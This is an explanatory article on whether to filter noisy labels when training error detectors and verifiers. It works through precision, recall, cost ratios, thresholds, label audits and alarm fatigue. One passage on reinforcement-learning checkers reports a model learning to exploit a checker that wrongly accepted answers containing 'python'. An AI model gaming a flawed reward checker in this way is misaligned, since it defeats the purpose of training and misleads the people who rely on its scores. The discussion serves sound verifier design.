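# Filtering Versus Volume in Training Data for Error Detectors: When Precision Gains Outweigh Recall Losses

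## What an error detector is and how training labels go wrong

An error detector is a machine-learning model for flagging items that appear to contain a mistake. An item may be a function in a program, a step in a mathematical solution, a radiology report or a chatbot's answer. A detector that checks the output of another model or a person is also called a verifier. One common verifier is the step checker, known in the research literature as a process reward model, which scores every step of a worked solution.

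Developers usually make a detector by further training an existing model on examples labelled "error" or "clean". Some of those labels, often a large share, are wrong. A developer can train on all the examples or remove the doubtful ones first.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a detector reads 10,000 items, of which 200 contain an error. It flags 250 items, and 150 of those really do contain one.

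| | Contains an error | Error-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 hits | 100 false alarms | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 misses | 9,700 correct passes | 9,750 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come from this two-by-two table, as *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains. "Positive" always means "contains an error". The base rate is the share of all items that contain an error, here 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain an error, here 150 of 250, or 60%. Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of error-free items that it flags, here 100 of 9,800, or about 1%. A reviewer who opens every flagged item will quickly notice the precision but won't see the 50 errors the detector missed.

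Accuracy is of little use when errors are rare. This detector is right on 98.5% of items, and a detector that never flags anything would be right on 98%. Researchers often report F1 instead, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This detector's F1 is 0.67. F1 weights precision and recall equally, even when misses and false alarms are not equally harmful.

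Most detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a decision threshold above which the score counts as a flag. The same detector might behave as follows at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Flagged | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 125 | 100 | 25 | 80% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Middle | 250 | 150 | 100 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Low | 600 | 180 | 420 | 30% | 90% | 0.45 |

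A precision-recall curve plots a detector's precision against its recall at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, while a detector that better separates errors from clean items has a higher curve. Flagging items at random gives a flat line at the base rate, which is 2% in this example.

Precision also depends on how common errors are, so a precision figure means little without the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier show this with 20 items and a classifier whose recall is 60% and whose false-positive rate is 40%. Its precision is 0.6 when ten of the items are positive and falls to 0.33 when only five are. The effect is larger in the running example. If half of the 10,000 items contained errors, the same recall and false-positive rate would yield 3,750 hits and about 51 false alarms, a precision of nearly 99%.

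### From labelled examples to a detector

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of one task. Khan and Misri (2026) describe a typical case in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. Each training row holds a message, a question about it and the expected answer. Training adjusts the whole network, whose main part has about 395 million parameters. The resulting model returns a probability for each possible answer.

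The adjustment works by penalising scores that disagree with the labels. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, use the standard penalty, cross-entropy, to train a step checker. With *y* = 1 for an item labelled "error", *y* = 0 for one labelled "clean", and *r* for the detector's score, the penalty for one item is

−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)].

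If a detector gives a faulty item a score of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 when the item is labelled "error" and 2.30 when it is wrongly labelled "clean". The wrong label therefore trains the detector to lower its score. The penalty formula uses the label, not whether the item is actually faulty, so the detector learns whatever the labeller did consistently, including mistakes.

### Where the labels come from

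Rare errors are expensive to label by hand. If 2% of items contain errors, an expert reads fifty items on average to find one, and each may take a long time to read. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, describe the usual compromise in medical imaging, where software extracts labels for a large collection from the text of health records and radiologists verify a small subset. Banks do much the same with automated fraud alerts, and investigators can check only a fraction of them.

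One easy източник of labels for software flaws is the static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it and warns about suspicious patterns. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many of these warnings come from low-confidence detections. Another source is the repair history. When programmers commit a security fix, a dataset builder can label the code before the fix "vulnerable" and the code after it "secure". This shortcut replaced expert judgement with data engineering and, according to Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, made much larger datasets possible.

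However, a fix may change a faulty parser, the functions that call it, its tests and some unrelated code. To check how this affects the labels, *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used AI agents to try to trigger the supposed flaw in each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three widely used datasets. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels and corrected 19.0%. Another 22.3% stayed undecided, because a failed attack does not show that the code is safe, and the agents could not properly test the remaining 1.5%.

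In mathematics, builders of step checkers often label a step by having a model continue the solution from that point several times. Under the rule that Xie and colleagues examined, a step counts as correct if any of eight continuations reaches the known answer. That measures whether the model can finish from there, which is a slightly different matter from whether the step is right. A capable model may notice a faulty step and repair it, leaving the step with a "clean" label. A weaker one may stumble after a sound step, which then gets an "error" label. Compared with human labels, the rule was right on between 61% and 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. (In this literature "positive" usually means a *correct* step, so a "false positive" there is a faulty step that passed.)

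Chatbot answers are commonly labelled by another language model acting as judge. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) asked a strong commercial model whether answers were faithful to their source documents, and its verdicts matched the final human labels 74.9% of the time. Individual annotators were about 77% accurate on these long documents after two rounds of training, so the researchers collected several votes per answer. Some builders avoid judging answers by prompting a model to write a mistaken one, but the model does not always comply, and the supposedly good answers may also contain mistakes.

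### Label noise, its direction and its pattern

Label noise means that some labels differ from the truth. In data for an error detector, faulty items can be labelled "clean" and clean items can be labelled "error". Zhu and colleagues give each kind of mistake its own rate, measured as a share of the items that are truly faulty or truly clean. They require the two rates to add up to less than one, since otherwise the labels stop being informative about the truth.

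When errors are rare, even low mislabelling rates can make most "error" labels false. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compared a language-model judge with human labels on 1,853 answers to factual questions. The judge agreed with the human labels 95% of the time. It labelled 4 of the 873 wrong answers correct (0.46%) and 83 of the 980 correct answers wrong (8.5%). Because nearly half of the answers were wrong, only about 9% of the judge's "error" labels were mistaken. At the same two rates, the judge would put "error" on 199 of the 200 faulty items and 830 of the 9,800 clean ones in the running example, so about four in five of its "error" labels would be false.

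Some labels are disputed because the item is ambiguous, not because the label is wrong. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) defines a label as incorrect when the item has a single true label but was given a different one, as when a dataset marks the city of Durban as a person. An ambiguous item has at least two valid labels. For example, "visiting" in "They were visiting relatives" can be a verb or an adjective. Labels are inconsistent when annotators label similar ambiguous items differently. Error detection has many ambiguous items because people disagree about whether an incomplete answer or awkward but working code counts as an error.

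The pattern of the noise matters as well as its direction. Class-conditional noise depends only on the true class. Zhu and colleagues give the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a roughly constant rate, whatever the picture's background or angle. Instance-dependent noise varies with the item, as when blurry X-rays are mislabelled more often than clear ones. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, consider this the more realistic case because labellers tend to get hard and ambiguous items wrong. The judge in Fujikawa and Sato's comparison made errors of this kind. The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incompletely phrased, so a detector trained on its labels could learn to flag hedging.

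Experiments often use class-conditional errors, the simpler pattern, because they are easy to create. For example, Khan and Misri replaced a fixed share of training answers with the option the model most often confused with the right one. Results from such experiments may not carry over to labels that are wrong mainly on difficult items.

### Removing, correcting and discounting examples

A developer who suspects a label is wrong can filter, relabel or down-weight the example, choices known collectively as curation. Filtering removes the example from the training set. Relabelling keeps the example but changes its label. Down-weighting keeps both but reduces the example's influence by multiplying its penalty during training by a number below one. A weight of zero has the same effect as filtering.

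A project can combine relabelling and filtering. Zhang and Chen relabelled functions where they had evidence that the original label was wrong, and filtered out those that remained undecided. Fujikawa and Sato only filtered. Their judge re-evaluated each answer it had first marked wrong, and they discarded the answer if the second verdict was "correct". This removed between 3% and 25% of the answers, depending on the dataset and the model that wrote them. Because the judge never re-evaluated answers it had first marked correct, the procedure could remove wrong "error" labels but not wrong "clean" ones.

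Finding labels that may be wrong is itself a detection problem, so a filter has its own misses and false alarms. Klie and colleagues separate methods that give a yes-or-no answer for each label from those that give a score, which again needs a threshold. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) notes that some filtering mistakes are more harmful than others, because a minority class may disappear from the filtered set entirely.

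### What "quality" means

People who favour a smaller set of "high-quality" examples may mean different things by "high-quality". Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no agreed definition of data quality, although most studies use the term to mean correctness. For an error detector, it helps to distinguish three properties: whether the labels are correct, whether the items resemble those the detector will check in use, and whether the set covers rare kinds of error.

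Correctly labeled examples can still be unlike the errors a detector needs to find. Early collections of vulnerable code had reliable labels because programmers wrote each flaw on purpose, but Nong and colleagues report that these flaws were easier to detect than real ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on a dataset of deliberately prompted chatbot mistakes and reached an F1 of 0.996 on its test items. The same method reached only 0.67 and 0.66 on two datasets of naturally occurring mistakes.

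Filtering for correctness can also reduce coverage. Suppose 20 of the 200 errors in the running example are of an unusual kind. A filtering model that has seen few examples of that kind will tend to assign them low confidence. *CARE* (2026) describes how a filter with one confidence cutoff for every class disproportionately rejects valid rare examples, because their uncertainty looks like label noise. The remaining labels may well be more accurate on average, but if the detector then misses all 20 unusual errors, its recall cannot exceed 90%.

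Removing examples can thus improve a training set in one respect and damage it in another. A developer needs to know when a smaller, cleaner set gives a better detector than a larger, dirtier one, and for whom it is better. A reviewer who spends the day dismissing false alarms would rank two detectors differently from a patient whose faulty report went unflagged.

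## Deciding what a false alarm and a missed error cost

To weigh the reviewer's wasted time against the patient's unflagged report, a developer has to assign a number to how bad each one is. Suppose the developer trains two detectors for the 10,000 items in the running example, one on all the labelled examples and one on a filtered set, and gets these results.

| | All examples | Filtered set | Change |
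|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 82% | −8 points |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1.5% | −3.5 points |
| Hits | 180 | 164 | −16 |
| Misses | 20 | 36 | +16 |
| False alarms | 490 | 147 | −343 |
| Precision | 27% | 53% | +26 points |

Precision rose by 26 points and recall fell by only 8, which sounds like a good bargain. But the two are shares of different totals, so their changes are not in the same unit. The counts are easier to weigh. The filtered detector lets through 16 more errors, and in return it spares reviewers 343 false alarms. Filtering pays if

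false alarms avoided × cost of one false alarm > errors newly missed × cost of one miss.

Filtering is worthwhile if the average missed error does less harm than about 21 false alarms. This break-even ratio is the number of false alarms avoided divided by the number of errors newly missed, here 343 / 16. If each false alarm wastes ten minutes, filtering is worthwhile when the average missed error does less than about three and a half hours' worth of damage. That may be true of clumsy error messages, but probably not of security holes.

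Medical statisticians have used the same trade since 2006 to compare diagnostic tests. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, call the number of false positives worth one true positive the "exchange rate". Dividing a test's false positives by that rate and subtracting the result from its true positives gives its net benefit. At an exchange rate of 9, the unfiltered detector has a net benefit of 180 − 490/9, or about 126 true positives, and the filtered one about 148. At a rate of 30, the unfiltered detector has the higher net benefit, about 164 compared with 159.

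### How the base rate moves the answer

If 20% of the items contain errors instead of 2%, and both detectors keep the same recall and false-positive rate, the unfiltered detector catches 1,800 errors and raises 400 false alarms, a precision of 82%. The filtered one catches 1,640 errors and raises 120 false alarms, a precision of 93%. Filtering now avoids 280 false alarms but misses 160 more errors. The break-even ratio therefore drops from 21 to 1.75, and few people would accept a missed error to avoid fewer than two false alarms.

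In general, with *b* for the base rate,

break-even ratio = [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × (fall in false-positive rate / fall in recall).

The second factor is 0.035 / 0.08, or about 0.44, in both cases. The first factor is 49 at a base rate of 2% and 4 at 20%. On a test set with equal numbers of errors and clean items, the first factor is 1, so the ratio is about 0.44 and the filter looks like a bad idea to anyone who considers a miss at least half as bad as a false alarm. A developer should therefore calculate the ratio at the base rate the detector will meet in use.

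Errors are often very rare. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, point out that if 1% of radiology reports contain an error, even a very sensitive model with a false-positive rate of 10% raises about ten false alarms for every error it finds. They criticise earlier studies for inserting artificial errors into test reports, which makes precision look much better than it would be in a hospital.

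### Where the prices come from

Training data does not show how much harm a missed error does. In medicine, researchers ask the people involved in the decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common recommendation is to set the threshold for advanced surgery at a 10% risk, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to at most 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

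Even a range that wide can be enough to choose a detector. If people disagreed as much about the running example, all of them would prefer the filtered detector at a 2% base rate, because even the highest ratio, 19, is below the break-even ratio of 21. At a 20% base rate, almost all of them would prefer the unfiltered one. The developer needs a more exact ratio only when the break-even ratio falls in the middle of the range.

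The same price also determines where to set the decision threshold. If a detector's scores are true probabilities, it should flag an item when the score exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss),

a rule that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits to Elkan. A miss that costs nine false alarms gives a threshold of 10%. But scores are often poor probabilities. In the data that Van Calster and colleagues used, the ovarian model underestimated the risk, with 23% more cancers than it predicted, and the threshold with the lowest expected cost was 6% rather than 10%. A developer can instead try many thresholds on separate, correctly labelled items and keep the cheapest. Both detectors need this treatment before a comparison, since raising the unfiltered detector's threshold would also cut false alarms and add misses.

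### What F1 and F-beta reward

Many researchers avoid setting a price by comparing F1 scores. Write *P* for precision and *R* for recall, so that F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). For small changes Δ*P* and Δ*R*, F1 changes by

2(*R*² Δ*P* + *P*² Δ*R*) / (*P* + *R*)².

If precision rises and recall falls, F1 goes up when *R*² times the gain in precision exceeds *P*² times the loss of recall. Dividing both sides by *PR* gives a more readable condition:

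recall × relative gain in precision > precision × relative loss of recall.

F1 thus rises most when the lower of precision and recall improves. The unfiltered detector has a precision of 27% and a recall of 90%, so a 3% relative gain in precision offsets a 10% relative loss of recall. If the two figures were swapped, offsetting the same loss would take a gain of about 33%. A filter that makes a detector more cautious will therefore tend to improve F1 when the original detector raised many false alarms, however serious a missed error is.

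F1 implicitly weighs misses against false alarms. Trading recall for precision raises F1 exactly when the break-even ratio is greater than 2/F1 − 1, where F1 is the original detector's score. In the running example, the unfiltered detector's F1 is 0.41, which gives a miss the same weight as 3.8 false alarms. At a 20% base rate, its F1 is 0.86 and the weight falls to 1.3, although a missed error does as much harm as before. Filtering raises F1 in both cases, from 0.41 to 0.64 and from 0.86 to 0.87, but the second increase would mislead anyone who thinks a miss is as bad as two false alarms.

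F-beta is a more flexible version for applications where, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) puts it, recall is β times as important as precision:

F-beta = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*).

Setting β to 1 gives F1, a larger β favours recall and a smaller one favours precision. The choice can reverse a result. At the 20% base rate, for example, filtering raises F1 but lowers F2 from 0.88 to 0.84. F-beta treats one miss as equivalent to (1 + β²)/F-beta − 1 false alarms, which for F2 is 7.2 at the 2% base rate and 4.7 at 20%, so β alone does not set how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) notes that the weight has to come from outside considerations. A developer who has worked those out might as well use them directly instead of choosing a β.

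Van Calster and colleagues go further and advise against F1 for medical models. F1 was the only one of the 32 measures they reviewed that failed both of their tests. A model with the correct probabilities does not necessarily get the best F1, and F1 mixes statistical performance with usefulness without properly accounting for the consequences of errors. F1 also ignores correct passes, which makes it hard to compare across settings. This matters less when a developer compares two detectors on the same items, because the number of false alarms then determines the number of correct passes.

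### OpenAI's code reviewer

One company has published the cost rule behind a detector in daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to review code changes and comment on possible bugs. They want each comment to have as high a value as possible of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

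The verification cost applies to every comment, because a developer has to check a comment before knowing whether it is right. Rearranging the formula shows that a comment is worth making when

P(correct) > (verification cost + false-alarm cost) / (cost saved + false-alarm cost).

Suppose checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a wrong comment does as much harm as losing another five. A bug that would waste five hours is worth mentioning even if the chance that it is real is only 5%, but a typing mistake that would waste five minutes is not worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain of it. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in someone's personal research notebook. A detector that reports such mistakes can waste people's time even if its precision is perfect.

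The code reviewer's designers accepted "modestly reduced recall" in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool and then get no protection from it. Teams can change this balance with written instructions that tell the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical bugs, as much as possible, or something in between. Training and better information reduced both missed errors and false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code, the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than a model that saw only the changed lines.

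Authors changed the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share was 46% for comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 53% for comments on human-written code. These figures are only a rough guide to precision, because an author may follow a bad suggestion or ignore a good one. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalls spending an hour on a comment that looked wrong but turned out to be right. The figures also don't measure recall, because a bug the reviewer missed produces no comment.

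Outside figures are similar, though they measure something slightly different. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on public Python projects. Developers marked 54.8% of Codex's comment threads as resolved, against 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot. These rates do not reliably rank the tools by precision. Nearly nine in ten of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, while many of Copilot's concerned documentation or style, which may be easier to settle. Unresolved threads are also not always false alarms. In a sample of 470 unresolved threads with replies, developers rejected the suggestion as incorrect in 67, accepted it in 114, and explained in another 112 that the code was that way on purpose.

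### Why checks used in training need a different balance

Trębacz and colleagues argue for the opposite priorities when a detector helps train a code-writing model through reinforcement learning. The model writes many programs, and an automated checker rewards those that pass. No human reads the false alarms, so OpenAI prefers an over-sensitive checker that catches as many mistakes as possible. A missed error does more harm here because the checker rewards the model for making it.

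*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, supports much of this argument. The most damaging missed errors are those that a model can learn to produce. In one experiment on arithmetic tasks, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" had a success rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Random mistakes by the checker mostly slowed learning. False alarms also reduced performance. In another study, correcting a checker's wrongful rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

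The evidence is weaker for random mistakes. When one team held a checker's overall usefulness constant, code-writing models scored 16.0 with mostly false alarms and 14.6 with mostly misses, against 20.8 with no mistakes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also swapped the two error rates. A checker that rejected half the correct programs and accepted 5% of the faulty ones led to a peak score of 0.896, and the reverse led to 0.878. The paper warns that such differences do not establish a general preference, partly because swapping the rates can change the checker's accuracy. (As with step checkers, a "false positive" here is a faulty item that passed, so advice in this literature to favour precision means catching more errors, which is recall for an error detector.)

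### Do people ignore noisy detectors?

OpenAI's case for precision depends on people neglecting a tool that is often wrong. Hospitals have studied this problem for years and call it alarm fatigue. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care call for any action, which is close to the unfiltered detector's precision of 27%. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, the average self-reported fatigue score was 27.6 among nurses who faced less than 30% non-actionable alarms and 35.4 among those who faced more than 70%. Nurses who feel tired of alarms may still answer them, so these scores don't show that false alarms lead to neglect.

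Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied behaviour instead, analysing more than a million reminders about recommended care shown to 112 clinicians. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and acceptance was also lower when a larger share of the reminders were repeats. However, clinicians did not become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over time, as they would if exposure alone dulled their attention. The researchers also cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Because they compared clinicians without changing anyone's alerts, other differences between the clinicians could explain part of the result.

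More recent figures suggest that an alert's effect depends heavily on its type. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54.2% and simple reminders 1.0%. People can also ignore reliable alerts. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds in both the high-reliability and low-reliability conditions.

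There is little direct evidence for code review. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined 98 abandoned code changes that only automated tools had reviewed. In 60.2% of them, at most 30% of the comments contained keywords for serious problems. They attribute some of the abandonment to noisy comments, but they did not calculate the same figure for merged changes, where such comments may have been just as common.

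It seems that people often neglect alerts that are frequent, repetitive or irrelevant, but that there is no fixed level of precision below which they stop responding. Even a little neglect could affect the decision to filter. The unfiltered detector raises 670 flags, of which 180 are correct, while the filtered detector raises 164 correct flags. If reviewers act on all 164 but overlook more than 16 of the 180 (about 9%), the filtered detector leads to more corrected errors as well as fewer false alarms. A developer can test this by giving reviewers each detector's flags and counting the errors they fix.

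But trusting the tool also carries a risk. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. If people check unflagged code less carefully because the tool is usually right, each missed error does more harm.

### Adding a second check

A developer can also keep the sensitive, unfiltered detector and have a second checker screen its flags before they reach the reviewer. Suppose that, out of 670 flags, the checker passes on 95% of the hits and removes 70% of the false alarms. The reviewer then sees 171 hits and 147 false alarms, which is seven more errors than the filtered detector finds, with the same number of false alarms.

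This works if the second check costs much less than a person's time and can tell hits from false alarms among the items the first detector flagged. The second condition is hard to meet when the two models make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Training the second checker on a different signal may help. Atlassian's *developer productivity improved with rovo dev* describes a separate model that screens AI review comments. It was trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments, labeled by whether they led to a code change. Those labels have the same weakness as OpenAI's figures, because developers sometimes ignore correct comments.

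Kim and colleagues tested a staged system on 1,000 real radiology reports. With a single prompt, the model found 12 errors and raised 179 false alarms. A version that extracted the relevant text, listed possible errors and then re-examined them found 14 errors and raised 74 false alarms. Precision rose from 6.3% to 15.9%, and the estimated total cost, at $3 per human review, fell from $586 to $270. The improvement may have come from the steps before the final check, because that check ran on 88 candidates and 88 reports still went to the human reviewers. The reviewers read only flagged reports, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

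A second checker can't recover errors that the first detector missed, because it receives only the items the first detector flags. Overall recall is the first detector's recall multiplied by the share of the real errors it flags that the second checker passes on. Even a perfect second checker would leave the 20 errors the unfiltered detector missed, or the 36 the filtered detector missed.

A planned second stage can therefore reverse the decision to filter. If a human check costs $3 and a missed error costs $45, or 15 times as much, filtering without a second stage saves $1,029 in false alarms and adds $720 in misses, so it pays. Adding the checker described above would cost one cent per item, close to what Kim and colleagues paid. The checker removes 70% of false alarms, so each one from the first detector would cost only about 91 cents on average. Filtering would then save $312 in false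 alarms and add $684 in misses. The $684 excludes the 5% of hits that the second checker would have lost anyway.

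## Auditing the labels before changing them

Before training either detector, a developer can often predict whether filtering will mainly reduce false alarms or misses. Clean items labelled "error" make a detector flag too much, and faulty items labelled "clean" make it flag too little. To find out which problem a dataset has, someone has to read a sample and compare the items with their labels.

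A dataset's reputation is no substitute for auditing its labels. *R+R* (2025) describes a collection of vulnerability repairs with a badge reserved for material that had passed "an independent audit", but the audit evidently did not cover the quality of the data.

### Drawing and relabelling a sample

The developer should draw two random samples, one from the items labelled "error" and one from those labelled "clean". If "error" labels are rare, a single sample of 100 items might include only five or ten of them, too few to estimate how often that label is wrong. The developer should then shuffle the two samples together and hide the original labels so that reviewers can't defer to them.

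Reviewers also need a written definition of an error that covers cases such as whether a function counts as vulnerable if the flaw is in a function it calls. Two people should judge each item separately, write down their reasons and then discuss the items they disagree on.

Reviewers should be allowed to answer "undecided". Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, had two security researchers review functions labelled vulnerable, with 15 minutes for each decision. In the Devign dataset, they judged 47 of 100 functions vulnerable and 50 not vulnerable, and reached no decision on three. The share of wrong labels is between 50% and 53%, depending on how one counts the undecided cases. Reviewing 300 functions from three datasets took more than 150 hours, or about half an hour per label.

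Searching for identical items with opposite labels takes much less work. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi found such conflicts in all four datasets they examined for *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023). The conflicts affected under 1% of entries in two datasets, but 47% in D2A, which was labelled with the help of a static analyser.

### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers can agree on most items simply because most items are clean. Suppose each reads the same 1,000 items and calls 20 of them faulty, but only five items are on both lists. They agree on 970 items, or 97%, even though each confirmed only a quarter of the errors the other found. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

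κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if they assigned the same numbers of "faulty" and "clean" labels at random. Here it is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96.1%, so kappa is only 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The two research teams above happened to audit 70 of the same functions. Zhang and Chen report that the teams agreed on 77.1% of these and would have agreed on 48.9% by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.771 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or 0.55, which researchers conventionally call "moderate". Reviewers on the same team agreed slightly more, with a kappa of 0.63 for Croft's team and 0.64 for Risse's, perhaps because teammates share a definition.

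Two reviewers can make the same mistake, so the new labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. If kappa is low, the definition probably needs more work before anyone calculates an error rate.

### From a sample to an error rate

Le and Babar (2024), in *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models*, checked 68 code changes that D2A had labelled as security fixes in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They judged 46 of the labels, or 68%, to be wrong. They chose a sample of this size to get a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at 90% confidence. At the more usual 95% confidence, with *p* for the share of wrong labels and *n* for the sample size, the interval is approximately

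*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.68 ± 1.96 √(0.68 × 0.32 / 68) = 0.68 ± 0.11,

or 57% to 79%. In FFmpeg, a video-processing library, 25 of 68 labels were wrong, which gives an interval of 25% to 48%. The two intervals don't overlap, although the same method produced both sets of labels. A developer who plans to use data from several sources should therefore audit each one.

This formula is unreliable when a sample contains few mistakes or none. If all 68 sampled "clean" labels are right, it gives an interval of zero to zero. The Wilson interval, a better approximation for such cases, has an upper limit of 3.84 / (68 + 3.84), or 5.3%.

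The developer needs a separate mislabelling rate for each class because an overall rate can be misleading. Suppose that in the running example the labeller gets all 200 faulty items right but mislabels 5% of the 9,800 clean ones. Only 4.9% of all labels are then wrong, but these 490 mistakes make up 71% of the "error" labels. If the labeller instead mislabelled 5% of the faulty items and no clean ones, only ten labels would be wrong, all of them among the 9,810 "clean" labels.

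Wrong "clean" labels are harder to find. In the first case, 9,310 items are labelled "clean". If a reviewer checks 68 of them and finds every label right, the upper limit on the share of wrong labels is 5.3%. That allows for about 500 hidden errors, more than twice the 200 errors that are labelled correctly. Lowering the limit to 0.2% would require checking about 1,900 items without finding a wrong label.

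Auditing is more efficient where errors are likely. The developer can train a preliminary detector, split the "clean" items into those it scores highly and the rest, and audit a random sample from each group. Multiplying each group's error rate by its size and adding the results estimates the total number of hidden errors. Auditing only the high-scoring items would find more errors per hour but would not show how many remain among the rest.

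### What wrong labels do to the scores

An audit measures what share of the items with each label are mislabeled. To work out the effect on a detector, the developer needs the rates at which clean and faulty items get the wrong label. In the example, 490 of the 690 items labeled "error" are actually clean. Another 9,310 clean items are labeled correctly, so the rate for clean items is 490 / 9,800, or 5%.

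Let *a* be the chance that a clean item is labelled "error", and *b* the chance that a faulty item is labelled "clean". Assume that the noise is class-conditional, so that these chances are the same for every item in a class. Let η be the true probability that an item with particular features contains an error. The item can get an "error" label by being faulty and correctly labelled, with probability (1 − *b*)η, or by being clean and mislabelled, with probability *a*(1 − η). Adding the two gives

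probability of an "error" label = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)η.

With enough data, a detector trained on these labels learns this noisy probability instead of η. If it flags items that score above one half, it is really flagging those for which

η > (½ − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

| Clean items labelled "error" (*a*) | Faulty items labelled "clean" (*b*) | True probability at which flagging starts | Effect |
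|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0.29 | Flags too much |
| 0% | 30% | 0.71 | Misses errors |
| 30% | 30% | 0.50 | No shift |

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) derived this shift. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon et al., 2015) extended the result to a wider family of labelling problems and showed that the noisy probability still rises with η as long as *a* and *b* sum to less than one. Items that are more likely to be faulty therefore still get higher scores.

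So the noise doesn't reduce the detector's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC depends only on how the detector ranks items, and is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

The developer can also correct the threshold. To flag items whose true probability of an error exceeds *t*, the threshold on the noisy scores should be *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*t*. With *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0 and *t* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.65.

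Low thresholds are especially sensitive to wrong "error" labels. In the running example, where *a* is 5% and *b* is zero, a threshold of one half corresponds to a true probability of 0.47, so it barely changes even though 71% of the "error" labels are wrong. But if a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the right threshold is 5%. Every item with any chance of being faulty has a noisy probability above 5%, so the detector would flag almost everything. Raising the threshold to 9.75% solves the problem.

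Natarajan and colleagues make a similar correction during training. When *a* is 0.3 and *b* is zero, they multiply the penalty by 0.35 for items labelled "error" and by 0.65 for items labelled "clean", because the "error" labels are less trustworthy. A developer who doesn't know the noise rates can try several weights instead. On one artificial dataset, their methods classified more than 88% of items correctly with 40% of the training labels corrupted.

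With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model and class-conditional noise, filtering therefore achieves nothing that a new threshold couldn't. It may still appear to help if a developer compares two detectors at a threshold of one half. Removing wrong "error" labels moves the point at which flagging starts from 0.29 back towards 0.50, so precision usually rises and recall falls, even if the detector ranks examples no better. Removing wrong "clean" labels moves that point down from 0.71, so recall rises instead.

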